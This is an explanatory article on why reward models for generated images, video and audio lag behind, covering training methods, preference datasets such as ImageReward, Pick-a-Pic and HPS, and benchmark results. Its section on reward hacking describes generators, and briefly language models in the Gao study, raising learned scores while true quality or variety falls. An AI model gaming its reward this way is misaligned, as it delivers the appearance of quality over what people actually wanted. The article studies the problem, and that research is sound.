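# Why reward modeling lags for generated images, video and audio

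## How a generator is trained against a learned score

A reward model is a program that scores the output of a generative AI system, such as a picture, video clip or song, by predicting how people would judge it. Developers use the scores to rank outputs and to train the generator to produce outputs that score higher. Training can require hundreds of thousands of judgments of newly generated pictures, so developers collect a limited number of human votes, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments.

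Training against a learned score comes from language models, where it is part of post-training, the further training of an already capable model. It is now also used for images, video and audio, where it has been harder to apply. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such training, puts fragile reward design first among three bottlenecks to its use in real products.

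### Making a picture out of noise

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to undo noise, and flow matching is the easier one to write down. Take a real picture x₀, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers, and a list of the same length full of random noise, x₁. Blend them:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the blend is the picture and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A neural network receives the blend, the value of t and a text description, and must predict the direction from picture to noise, x₁ − x₀. Training repeats this over a huge number of captioned pictures and penalizes the squared error. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, gets a direction from the network, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open image generator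 used in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), takes 40 such steps by default.

In a diffusion model the network typically predicts the noise, and the sampler often adds a little fresh noise at each step, so one starting point can lead to different pictures. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two designs as versions of one idea, a gradual transport of noise into data that fixes coarse structure before fine detail. Nearly the same method works for video, which is a longer list of numbers with a time axis, and for sound, which is already a list of numbers. Many systems work in a compressed space and use a separate network, the decoder, to turn the result into pixels. A few generators, including Janus-Pro, instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

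In this training, the network learns to imitate its data, including dull and ugly pictures, with no measure of quality. Developers therefore want a second stage that pushes its output toward what people like.

### Features, and a first reward model

Raw pixels are a poor basis for scoring, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in every pixel. Reward models therefore usually start from a feature encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image, video or sound into a shorter list of numbers called features. Inputs with similar content get similar features.

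*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known encoder for images. OpenAI trained its two networks, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs allows N × N pairings of an image with a caption, of which only N are real. Training raises the similarity of features for the real pairings and lowers it for all the others. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings. After training, the similarity between the features of a prompt and a picture is a crude measure of whether the picture fits the prompt.

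A pretrained encoder's features can be turned into a reward model with relatively few human ratings. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear formula over CLIP features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. ImageReward and HPS, which predict choices between pictures, were also built from pretrained vision-language encoders, and the Fréchet distances that researchers use to grade whole collections of outputs rely on encoder features too. If the encoder discards a detail, no formula fitted to its features can recover it, and CLIP can discard any detail that doesn't help match captions to pictures.

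### From votes to a score

People use a ten-point scale in different ways, so most datasets record a simpler judgment: which of two outputs for the same prompt a person prefers. Each recorded choice is called a preference pair. Developers turn these pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952.

Suppose every output has a positive strength s, and that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. Then A wins with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = eʳ, divide top and bottom by s(A), and the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

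P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of r(A) − r(B). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the rule predicts that about 69 people in 100 choose A.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the votes in the dataset become as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimize:

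loss = − average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

In the example, the loss is 0.37 for a vote for the first output and 1.17 for a vote for the second. Lai and colleagues work out the correction that each vote applies to the gap between the scores, which is the actual result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. A vote for the first output widens the gap with a correction of size 0.31, and a vote for the second narrows it with a correction of size 0.69. If people split 69 to 31, these corrections balance on average and the gap settles at 0.8.

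A score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The gap between two scores measures how lopsided the vote is, not how much better the winner is. A slight improvement that every rater notices produces a larger gap than a great improvement that divides them. The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it picks the output that people picked. Guessing gives 50%. Annotator agreement, the rate at which people make the same choice on the same pair, limits this accuracy. If raters split 69 to 31 on every pair, a model that always predicts the majority choice matches single votes only 69% of the time.

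Elo ratings, used in chess and on public leaderboards of AI models, apply the same rule on a different scale. For a rating difference d, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so one unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The gap of 0.8 becomes 139 Elo points, and a player with that lead can expect to win 69% of the game points against an opponent.

### Three ways to use the score

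The simplest way to use a learned score is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. It draws N outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the top one. With N = 16, there is a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that the output it keeps is in the top 5% of what the generator makes for that prompt, as ranked by the reward model. But if the generator makes a good output only once in ten thousand tries, 16 draws will include one about 0.16% of the time. Ma and colleagues note that selection in general works only where the generator already produces good samples often enough. Best-of-N also multiplies the compute needed for every picture by N for as long as it is used.

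Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. It usually deals with a chain of actions that ends in a reward, as in a game. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) applied it to picture generators in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called DDPO that treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt plus the current noisy picture, the action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next, and the reward arrives once, when the picture is finished. The probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture is intractable to compute, but each step draws from a bell curve around the network's prediction, and the probability of that draw has a simple formula. Training can therefore make the steps that led to high rewards more likely.

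DDPO treats the reward as a black box, so the reward can be something as simple as file size. In experiments, a generator rewarded for pictures that compress well dropped backgrounds and smoothed what remained, while one rewarded for pictures that compress badly added high-frequency noise and sharp edges.

Flow-matching models need one more change because their denoising steps are deterministic, which leaves training nothing to explore. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) adds noise at every step and corrects the step's direction so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. It then generates a group of pictures for one prompt and grades each by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four pictures with rewards of 1.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 get grades of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training uses 10 denoising steps per picture instead of the 40 used in normal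 generation, which makes it more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

Because of the division, rewards of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 yield the same four grades as before. When a group of pictures is about equally good, the method magnifies tiny differences in the reward model's scores, some of which will be noise.

Methods of this family commonly credit the single final reward equally to every step. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives early steps credit for a result they barely determined, and that training on late steps, when the picture has settled, overfits fine detail and makes exploitation of the reward worse.

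The third use relies on the scorer being a neural network. A human preference has no gradient (*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, 2025), but a network's score does. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed this gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps into the generator's weights. Their method, DRaFT, raised the LAION aesthetics score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Passing the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps could make it explode, and they got the best reward for the computing time by passing it back through only the last one.

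ReFL, an earlier method, stops partway through denoising and scores the network's one-step estimate of the finished picture. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists extensions to video, including VADER, which applies truncated gradients of this kind to video diffusion models. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report on a commercial-scale family of image and video generators, divides reward-based training into methods that need the reward's gradient and methods that don't. It also cites evidence that reward models give steadier feedback when they compare two pictures than when they score one alone.

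### The KL penalty, and training without a reward model

A generator that follows a score without restraint can wander far from anything it learned in its original training. Developers therefore subtract a charge for wandering. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − β × KL(new generator, starting generator)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the new generator's outputs have moved from those of the old one, and β sets the price. The best solution has a neat form. Each output's new probability is its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one.

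For example, if two pictures were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.8, training with β = 1 makes the higher-scoring picture 2.2 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes nearly 3,000 times as likely. The generator then produces the higher-scoring picture almost exclusively, even though a gap of 0.8 corresponds to only a 69–31 split of opinion. This helps if the reward model ranked the two correctly, but if it ranked them the wrong way round, the picture that the generator favors is the worse one.

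Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, color and position. Training on that check raised accuracy from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty. But DeQA, a separate score for image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Training with the penalty took longer. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that the penalty discourages every departure from the starting generator, including the improvements that training is meant to produce. They propose applying it to only about a tenth of the samples, those whose reward differs most from other scorers' ratings.

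The formula for the best solution also allows a shortcut. Solved for the reward, it gives

r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant, since both pictures in a pair share a prompt. The resulting method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the generator directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. Whole-picture probabilities take too much computation for diffusion models, so Diffusion-DPO works with single denoising steps. It lowers the network's error on the preferred picture, relative to the starting model, and raises it on the rejected one. Lai and colleagues value its stability. But DPO doesn't correct the votes, so the generator is also trained on any careless choices and any comparisons of pictures unlike the ones it makes now.

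### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. Under a stricter formal definition from He and colleagues, a reward is hackable if some generator that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the generator that training started from. Loss of variety also counts as reward hacking. Clark and colleagues' generator improved at first and then collapsed into producing near-identical, high-scoring images.

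Researchers can't measure the true objective directly, so they use a held-out metric, one that plays no part in training. The metric is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a preference model, without the penalty, their quality metrics did not drop, even though the pictures showed that different random starts had begun to give almost the same image. They suspect the metrics did not drop because they overlap with PickScore.

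### What text has that pictures lack

Papers on image generation often explain the problem by contrasting images with language. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, write that text offers verifiable signals such as correctness, while rewards for images are mostly imperfect proxies for human preference. This contrast holds for some of what language models do. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run code against tests. Rewards computed by a fixed check like these are called verifiable rewards, and for such tasks the check covers most of what the user wanted.

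No fixed check settles whether a eulogy is moving or a piece of advice is wise, so developers who train language models for such work also depend on learned scores. Reward hacking occurs there too. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against learned rewards, using a larger reward model in place of a human judge. With enough optimization, the larger model's score began to fall while the learned reward kept rising.

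Some properties of pictures can be checked. Liu and colleagues reward a count of objects by 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For text inside a picture, they count the letters that would need correcting, so a sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN also gets 0.75. Training on the text check raised the accuracy of rendered text from 59% to 92%. But a picture with correct text can still be ugly, and even these fixed checks rely on a neural network to find the objects or read the letters, and that network can make mistakes.

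Image, video and audio generation lack the large block of tasks where a check captures nearly everything that matters. Like open-ended writing, they depend on learned scores. Whether those scores are also worse than the ones used for writing, and why, is an empirical question.

### Proposed reasons for the lag

Eight explanations come up repeatedly. They overlap, and several could hold at once.

- There is no checkable answer. If this were the whole story, rewards that do come from a fixed check would be safe to maximize, and the fall in image quality when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a penalty already counts against that.
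- One vote mixes several qualities. A rater who clicks on the left picture may like its colors, its realism or its fit to the prompt, and a Bradley–Terry score has room for a single number. Majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. On this account, separate scores for separate qualities should help.
- Scores miss local defects. A sixth finger takes up very little of a picture and seldom changes its caption. Hong and colleagues found that none of the existing scorers they tried consistently marked down pictures with obvious structural faults.
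- The outputs are continuous. A sentence changes by whole words, but training can shift a million pixel values at once by amounts too small to notice, and a reward gradient gives the direction that pays. Methods that use the gradient should then be the quickest to hack.
- Preference data ages. Votes on the pictures of an old generator concern faults that a new one may no longer have. He and colleagues hold that learned rewards are accurate only within the range of their training data, and Lai and colleagues advise collecting pairs from models close to the one in training.
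- Some standard metrics exist only for whole sets. A Fréchet distance compares a large collection of outputs with a large collection of real examples, and gives no grade to any one picture that training could reward.
- Video and sound add time. Every frame of a clip can look right while the motion is impossible. Liu and colleagues expect that video will need more advanced reward models than simple detectors and trackers, and a balance between realism, smoothness and coherence that is hard to tune.
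- Votes on video and sound are scarce. A rater takes in two stills at a glance but has to sit through two clips or two songs, so the same budget buys fewer pairs. If scarcity is the main cause, the gap to still images should shrink as the datasets grow.

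## How ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPS turn human choices into scores

Before large sets of votes on generated pictures existed, developers made do with scores designed for other jobs. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced one as a way to judge a photograph's caption without comparing it to captions written by people. The score takes CLIP's features for the image and for the text and measures the angle between them. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

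CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text features, image features), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The score is 2.5 times the cosine, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. To grade a generator, researchers replace the caption with the prompt and the photograph with the generated picture. The score then mostly measures how well the picture matches the prompt, so a smeared, badly lit picture of a dog can still score well if the prompt asked for a dog.

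The LAION aesthetics predictor scores the picture without the prompt, as *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out, so an attractive picture of a cat can score highly when the user asked for a dog. It is also unclear which visual qualities the predictor rewards. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the web images that it rates 6.5 or higher and found that about 52% came from 25 websites, many of them used by independent artists and photographers. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports the same audit's conclusion that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. But *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) found that the open-source predictor strongly favored oil paintings, and trained a replacement. Both findings could be right for different collections of images.

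In 2023 several research groups began to publish datasets of people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt. Neither of the earlier scores was trained on such choices. Three of the resulting reward models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, are still in wide use.

### ImageReward: trained annotators with a rulebook

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people wrote for the image generator Stable Diffusion and the images it produced. An algorithm selected 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images, from 1.8 million.

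The judges worked for a data-labeling company and had to pass a test first. They graded each picture from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, and ticked boxes for specific faults. Then they ranked all the pictures for that prompt by dragging them into five slots, with at most two in each. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the grades.

ImageReward's annotation guidelines defined the best picture as "the most image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmless for the given text". Fidelity meant that things are shaped correctly, for example that Spider-Man has two legs and a unicorn has one horn. Harmlessness ruled out pornographic, violent, demeaning or disturbing pictures. When these aims conflicted, the guidelines said that "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment" for most tasks. They made an exception for a picture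 that matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse on the other two.

ImageReward collected 136,892 preference pairs from 8,878 prompts. The pairs come from far fewer separate human judgments, because one person ranked all the pictures for a prompt. Ranking nine pictures yields up to 32 pairs, even with the four ties that the ranking slots force. If that person misread the prompt, many of those pairs are wrong for the same reason.

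The reward model starts from BLIP, a pretrained vision-language encoder that processes the picture and the prompt jointly, and a small network on top produces the score. Xu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. It overfitted quickly, and they got the best result by freezing 70% of the encoder's layers. Its accuracy on 6,399 test pairs was 65.1%, compared with 54.8% for CLIP similarity and 57.4% for the LAION predictor. The test votes came from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than other annotators did, so they are probably cleaner than the training votes. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

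### Pick-a-Pic: users judging their own prompts

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) argues against using paid judges, who have no stake in the picture and can only guess what the prompt's author had in mind. It collected choices from users of a free web app instead. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The app replaced the losing picture with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with further training.

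The instruction was a single line, "Click the image you personally prefer" (quoted in Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*). There were no criteria and no rules for conflicts. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media, required them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and banned those who clicked unreasonably fast.

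The version of Pick-a-Pic used for the published results has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Prompts repeated more than 50 times account for about 35% of the examples, so in training, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears.

Pick-a-Pic's reward model, PickScore, is a large CLIP model fine-tuned on people's votes between pairs of images. Like CLIP, it multiplies text features by image features, but the features now reflect what people chose. A tie counts as half a vote for each image. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

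PickScore's reported accuracy is 70.5%, but the metric is unusual because it gives partial credit for ties. A scorer earns one point for giving the same answer as the user, half a point if exactly one of them declares a tie, and nothing otherwise. Always answering "tie" would therefore earn at least half a point on every pair. The paper's random baseline and the LAION predictor both get 56.8%, and CLIP gets 60.8%.

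Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%, and Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" on this basis. That claims too much, because with 500 test examples each figure has a sampling error of about two points, nearly as large as the gap between PickScore and the experts. The experts were also guessing what a stranger wanted, as the paper acknowledges. Their 68.0% does show how much of a user's choice is hard to predict from the prompt and the two pictures alone, which are also PickScore's only inputs.

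### HPSv2 and HPSv3: from average viewers to a wider range of pictures

The first Human Preference Score (HPS) used about 25,000 choices from a Discord channel run by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) wanted more varied pictures and cleaner prompts. In DiffusionDB, 15% of prompts named the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contained "artstation", the name of an art website. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as plain sentences, and added captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

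Nine generators, including DALL·E 2, CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, supplied pictures to be ranked alongside the COCO photographs. Five of the nine appear only in the test data. Fifty-seven contractors without art training had to rank the pictures "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both image quality and match to the prompt. They had to favor a picture that looked better and had fewer distortions even when another matched the prompt better, and use the prompt only to decide between pictures of similar appeal.

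The dataset, HPDv2, has 798,090 pairwise choices. Of these, 645,090 come from the training set, which has 107,515 groups of four pictures. One person ranked each group, and each ranking gives six pairs. In the test set, ten people ranked each group. HPSv2, the model trained on these choices, is again a large CLIP model, and its reported accuracy is 83.3%. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by their accuracy on the test set itself, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, because the learning rates they tried all gave between 81.8% and 83.3%.

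For HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues collected 1.17 million comparisons. They ran the prompts from HPDv2 through newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3. They also gathered 57,759 high-quality photographs, had vision-language models caption them, and gave the captions to generators to produce images for comparison with the photographs. Finally, they included pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, along with its users' choices among four candidates.

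Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair outside the Midjourney part, after passing a test that compared their choices with those of 20 professional artists. They were instructed to weigh fine detail, rendered text, artistry and aesthetics, to ignore image size, and not to "only consider the text and image correlation". In two examples in the paper, judgments took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, which leaves little time to check details such as the number of fingers.

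HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It predicts a bell curve of possible scores for each picture rather than a single score. To predict which of two pictures a person will prefer, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both pictures' curves. A wide curve moves the prediction toward 50%, so an erratic vote on a hard pair affects training less. Using curves added only 0.6 points of accuracy on the new test set, bringing HPSv3 to 76.9%.

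### Three instructions, three quantities

For the prompt "a cat with two horns", a judge might have to choose between a beautiful cat without horns and a horned cat with a smudged face. Under the HPDv2 rules, the hornless cat wins because looks come first. It usually wins under the ImageReward rules too, but the horned cat wins if the smudge is light enough. In Pick-a-Pic, the choice depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt cared about the horns. Only the ImageReward guidelines tell judges to mark down a gory picture, even if it is well drawn.

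The three models therefore predict different things, because each is fitted to a different set of votes. ImageReward estimates how a trained annotator would judge an image. PickScore estimates which image an enthusiast with a specific goal would choose, and HPSv2 estimates which image an ordinary viewer would prefer when the prompt is a secondary concern. All three outputs are called "human preference", and papers often report them side by side as if they measured the same thing.

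To separate the effect of the votes from that of the model's design, Ma, Shui and colleagues trained the same network on one dataset at a time and tested it on all of them. The last row shows the final HPSv3, trained on a mixture that includes parts of the three older datasets.

| Votes used in training | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
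| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| HPSv3 mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

On each of the three older tests, the best single source of training votes is the dataset that the test came from. The drop from training on another dataset instead is largest on Pick-a-Pic, at about six points. Differences in instructions can't explain the whole drop, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, generators and judges.

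On HPDv2, the LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, picks the winner 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 65.1% for CLIP. On Pick-a-Pic, it does no better than the random baseline, and CLIP beats it. This is the pattern to expect if HPDv2's judges put looks first while Pick-a-Pic's users wanted images that matched their prompts. But the predictor's high score on HPDv2 could also arise because the dataset compares strong generators with very weak ones, whose pictures are easy to spot without the prompt.

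Mannering and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by having 47 people rank sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and some by "aesthetic preference". The second wording led people to favor attractive faces more strongly (p = 0.028). The instructions behind the three datasets differ by far more than these few words.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

People disagree even when they follow the same instruction. In ImageReward, two annotators made the same choice on 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%. In HPDv2, two annotators agreed on 78.1%. A simple model can estimate the limit on a scorer's accuracy from these agreement rates.

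Assume that every pair has a majority view, and that each annotator matches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both match the majority view or both miss it:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If annotators agree with each other 65% of the time, a perfect scorer, one that always picks the majority view, would match single votes only about 77% of the time. At HPDv2's agreement rate of 78.1%, it would match 87.5% of them.

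The model assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is false. Wu and colleagues report 93.1% agreement on pairs comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and 65.2% on pairs comparing 2.0 with its predecessor, version 1.4. Uneven difficulty lowers the ceiling. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs and chooses at random on the other half. Average agreement is then 75%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But even a perfect scorer would predict only 75% of choices correctly, all of them in the first half and half of them in the second.

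The true ceiling generally lies between a and the formula's value. For ImageReward, that range is 65% to 77%, so the model's accuracy of 65.1% could be close to the ceiling or 12 points below it. HPSv3 reaches 66.8% on the same test, so ImageReward had some room to improve. The ceiling can be checked directly on HPDv2, because ten people judged each group. A single annotator matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, slightly below the formula's 87.5%, as expected when difficulty varies.

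Xu and colleagues also report that annotators matched the majority's choice only 53.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% of the time they matched each other. Ties within the group might explain the discrepancy, and the sample was small (40 prompts), but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 65.3%.

The ceiling also depends on whether accuracy is measured against single votes or a combined ranking. HPSv2's 98.8% accuracy on comparisons of GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0 is above the formula's 96.4% limit for single votes at that level of agreement. The test must therefore use the annotators' combined ranking, in which much of the individual noise cancels out. This means HPSv2's overall 83.3% isn't directly comparable with ImageReward's 65.1%. It is better compared with the 85.0% of a single annotator, so HPSv2 predicted the group slightly less well than one more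 person would have.

It is also doubtful that annotators err independently. Those who studied the same guidelines can make the same mistakes, which raises agreement without bringing their choices closer to what the public likes. And there may be no single majority view worth finding. Pick-a-Pic records which user cast each vote, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit separate rewards to the 631 users with the most recorded choices. A scorer given the voter's identity can in principle beat the common ceiling, because some of the disagreement that looks like noise comes from stable individual tastes.

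Some evidence suggests that the older scorers were limited more by the votes they were trained on than by their encoders. When Ma, Shui and colleagues trained their much larger network on ImageReward's votes alone, it reached 65.5%, compared with 65.1% for the original ImageReward. When they trained it on HPDv2's votes alone, it reached 82.3%, one point below HPSv2.

A low ceiling on agreement on single pairs matters less when ranking generators, because random errors cancel in an average. Xu and colleagues averaged ImageReward's scores over 1,000 pictures from each of six generators and got the same order as human judges. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection require harder comparisons, between pictures that one generator made for the same prompt. These pictures tend to be close in quality, and Wu and colleagues found that agreement was lowest between generators of similar quality.

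### How the votes age

ImageReward's pictures come from 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. HPDv2 has none from a generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the newest pictures in the original Pick-a-Pic come from early versions of Stable Diffusion XL. These generators made gross errors. ImageReward's annotators reported malformed, missing or duplicated body parts in about 21% of pictures, and they also marked blur and objects repeated by mistake. A scorer trained on such pairs can do well by detecting these faults. When neither picture has them, the choice depends on details that seldom decided the old votes, such as skin texture, small lettering or plausible lighting.

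The older scorers do much worse on newer pictures. Between the HPDv2 and HPDv3 tests, PickScore fell from 79.8% to 65.6%, HPSv2 from 83.3% to 65.3% and ImageReward from 74.0% to 58.6%. CLIP, which was never trained on preference votes, also fell, from 65.1% to 48.6%, so most of the drop could be because the new pairs are harder to tell apart, not because the scorers are old.

The table above has a better test, in which the same network gets 66.6% on HPDv3 after training on HPDv2's votes and 76.9% after training on the HPSv3 mixture. The ten-point gap is probably an upper estimate of the accuracy lost to ageing, because the mixture is also larger than HPDv2. Much of the mixture also comes from the same annotation process as the test, so the network learned those judges' habits too.

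Unlike the images from newer generators, the photographs in HPDv3 are meant to mark the top of the quality scale. HPDv2 also had photographs, but Ma, Shui and colleagues considered them low in quality, so a scorer trained on that data could learn little about how good a picture can be. However, an aesthetic model selected the new photographs, keeping the best-scoring 10% in each category, so the top of the scale depends on what that model scores highly.

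Scoring newer pictures also seems to require a better encoder. With the same training data, a CLIP version of HPSv3 reached 63.5% on HPDv3, a version with two billion parameters reached 66.3%, and the full version reached 76.9%. This is consistent with the idea that CLIP's features capture a mangled hand but lose the finer differences that now determine people's choices. However, the comparison may understate CLIP's ability, because the training settings may not have suited it. The same CLIP version scored 62.4% on ImageReward's test, where HPSv2, built on the same encoder, gets 65.7%.

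Human votes on images start to go out of date as soon as they are collected. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv3, from August 2025, scores 59.4% on the newer images in Multimodal RewardBench 2. About 47% of HPSv3's training pairs came from the older datasets ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2.

Ma, Shui and colleagues also filtered the newly annotated pairs, keeping only those where confidence in the winner was at least 95%. This removes careless votes, but also close calls. A generator in training mostly produces images that are hard to choose between, and Flow-GRPO magnifies even tiny differences between their scores. The scorer therefore has the most influence on the kind of pair that the filter removed from its training data.

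## Testing image reward models on Multimodal RewardBench 2

The best-known accuracy figures for ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 come from tests on their own datasets. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tests all three on the same set of pictures from newer generators. The benchmark has four tasks, each with 1,000 preference pairs: generating pictures from text, editing pictures, answering with a mix of text and pictures, and reasoning about pictures. The text-to-image task takes its prompts from five existing benchmarks and its pictures from eight generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

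Hu and colleagues also tested VLM judges, which are general vision-language models such as GPT-5. A VLM judge receives the prompt, two images and written criteria, and picks the better image. It needs no training on preference votes.

### How the benchmark selects its pairs

Nine VLM judges first compared every candidate pair twice, with the image order swapped the second time. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of its 18 verdicts agreed, which means at least 17.

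Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair without knowing which generator had made which picture. They graded both pictures for faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality and correct lettering, and recorded an overall preference on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues dropped a pair if the three ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority vote was a tie. This left about half of the annotated pairs. On the remaining text-to-image pairs, annotators agreed 95.3% of the time, excluding ties.

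The scorers under test also get each pair in both orders, and both verdicts count. Many VLM judges favor whichever picture comes first, and a judge that always chose the first picture would score exactly 50%.

The filter may affect the ranking of the judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine models used for filtering, but Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B were not. Near-unanimous verdicts are usually right, so the filter mostly removes pairs that those nine models would have judged correctly. A judge from outside the group probably loses fewer correct answers, which could make its score look slightly better relative to theirs.

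### The first results

| Scorer | Type | Text-to-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | feature similarity | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | reward model | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | reward model | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | probability of "yes" | 58.3% |
| PickScore | reward model | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | reward model | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | reward model | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | VLM judge | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VLM judge | 64.1% |
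| GPT-5 | VLM judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VLM judge | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. ImageReward is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and the order of the five scorers between 58% and 61% could easily change in a new sample.

VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Two pictures that would both get a "yes" can therefore get different scores, such as 0.83 and 0.71. The method uses no human votes and, like CLIPScore, measures only the match to the prompt.

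UnifiedReward is a vision-language model further trained on human preferences. It judges image generation, video generation and image understanding. It writes its assessment as text, and can grade one output or compare two.

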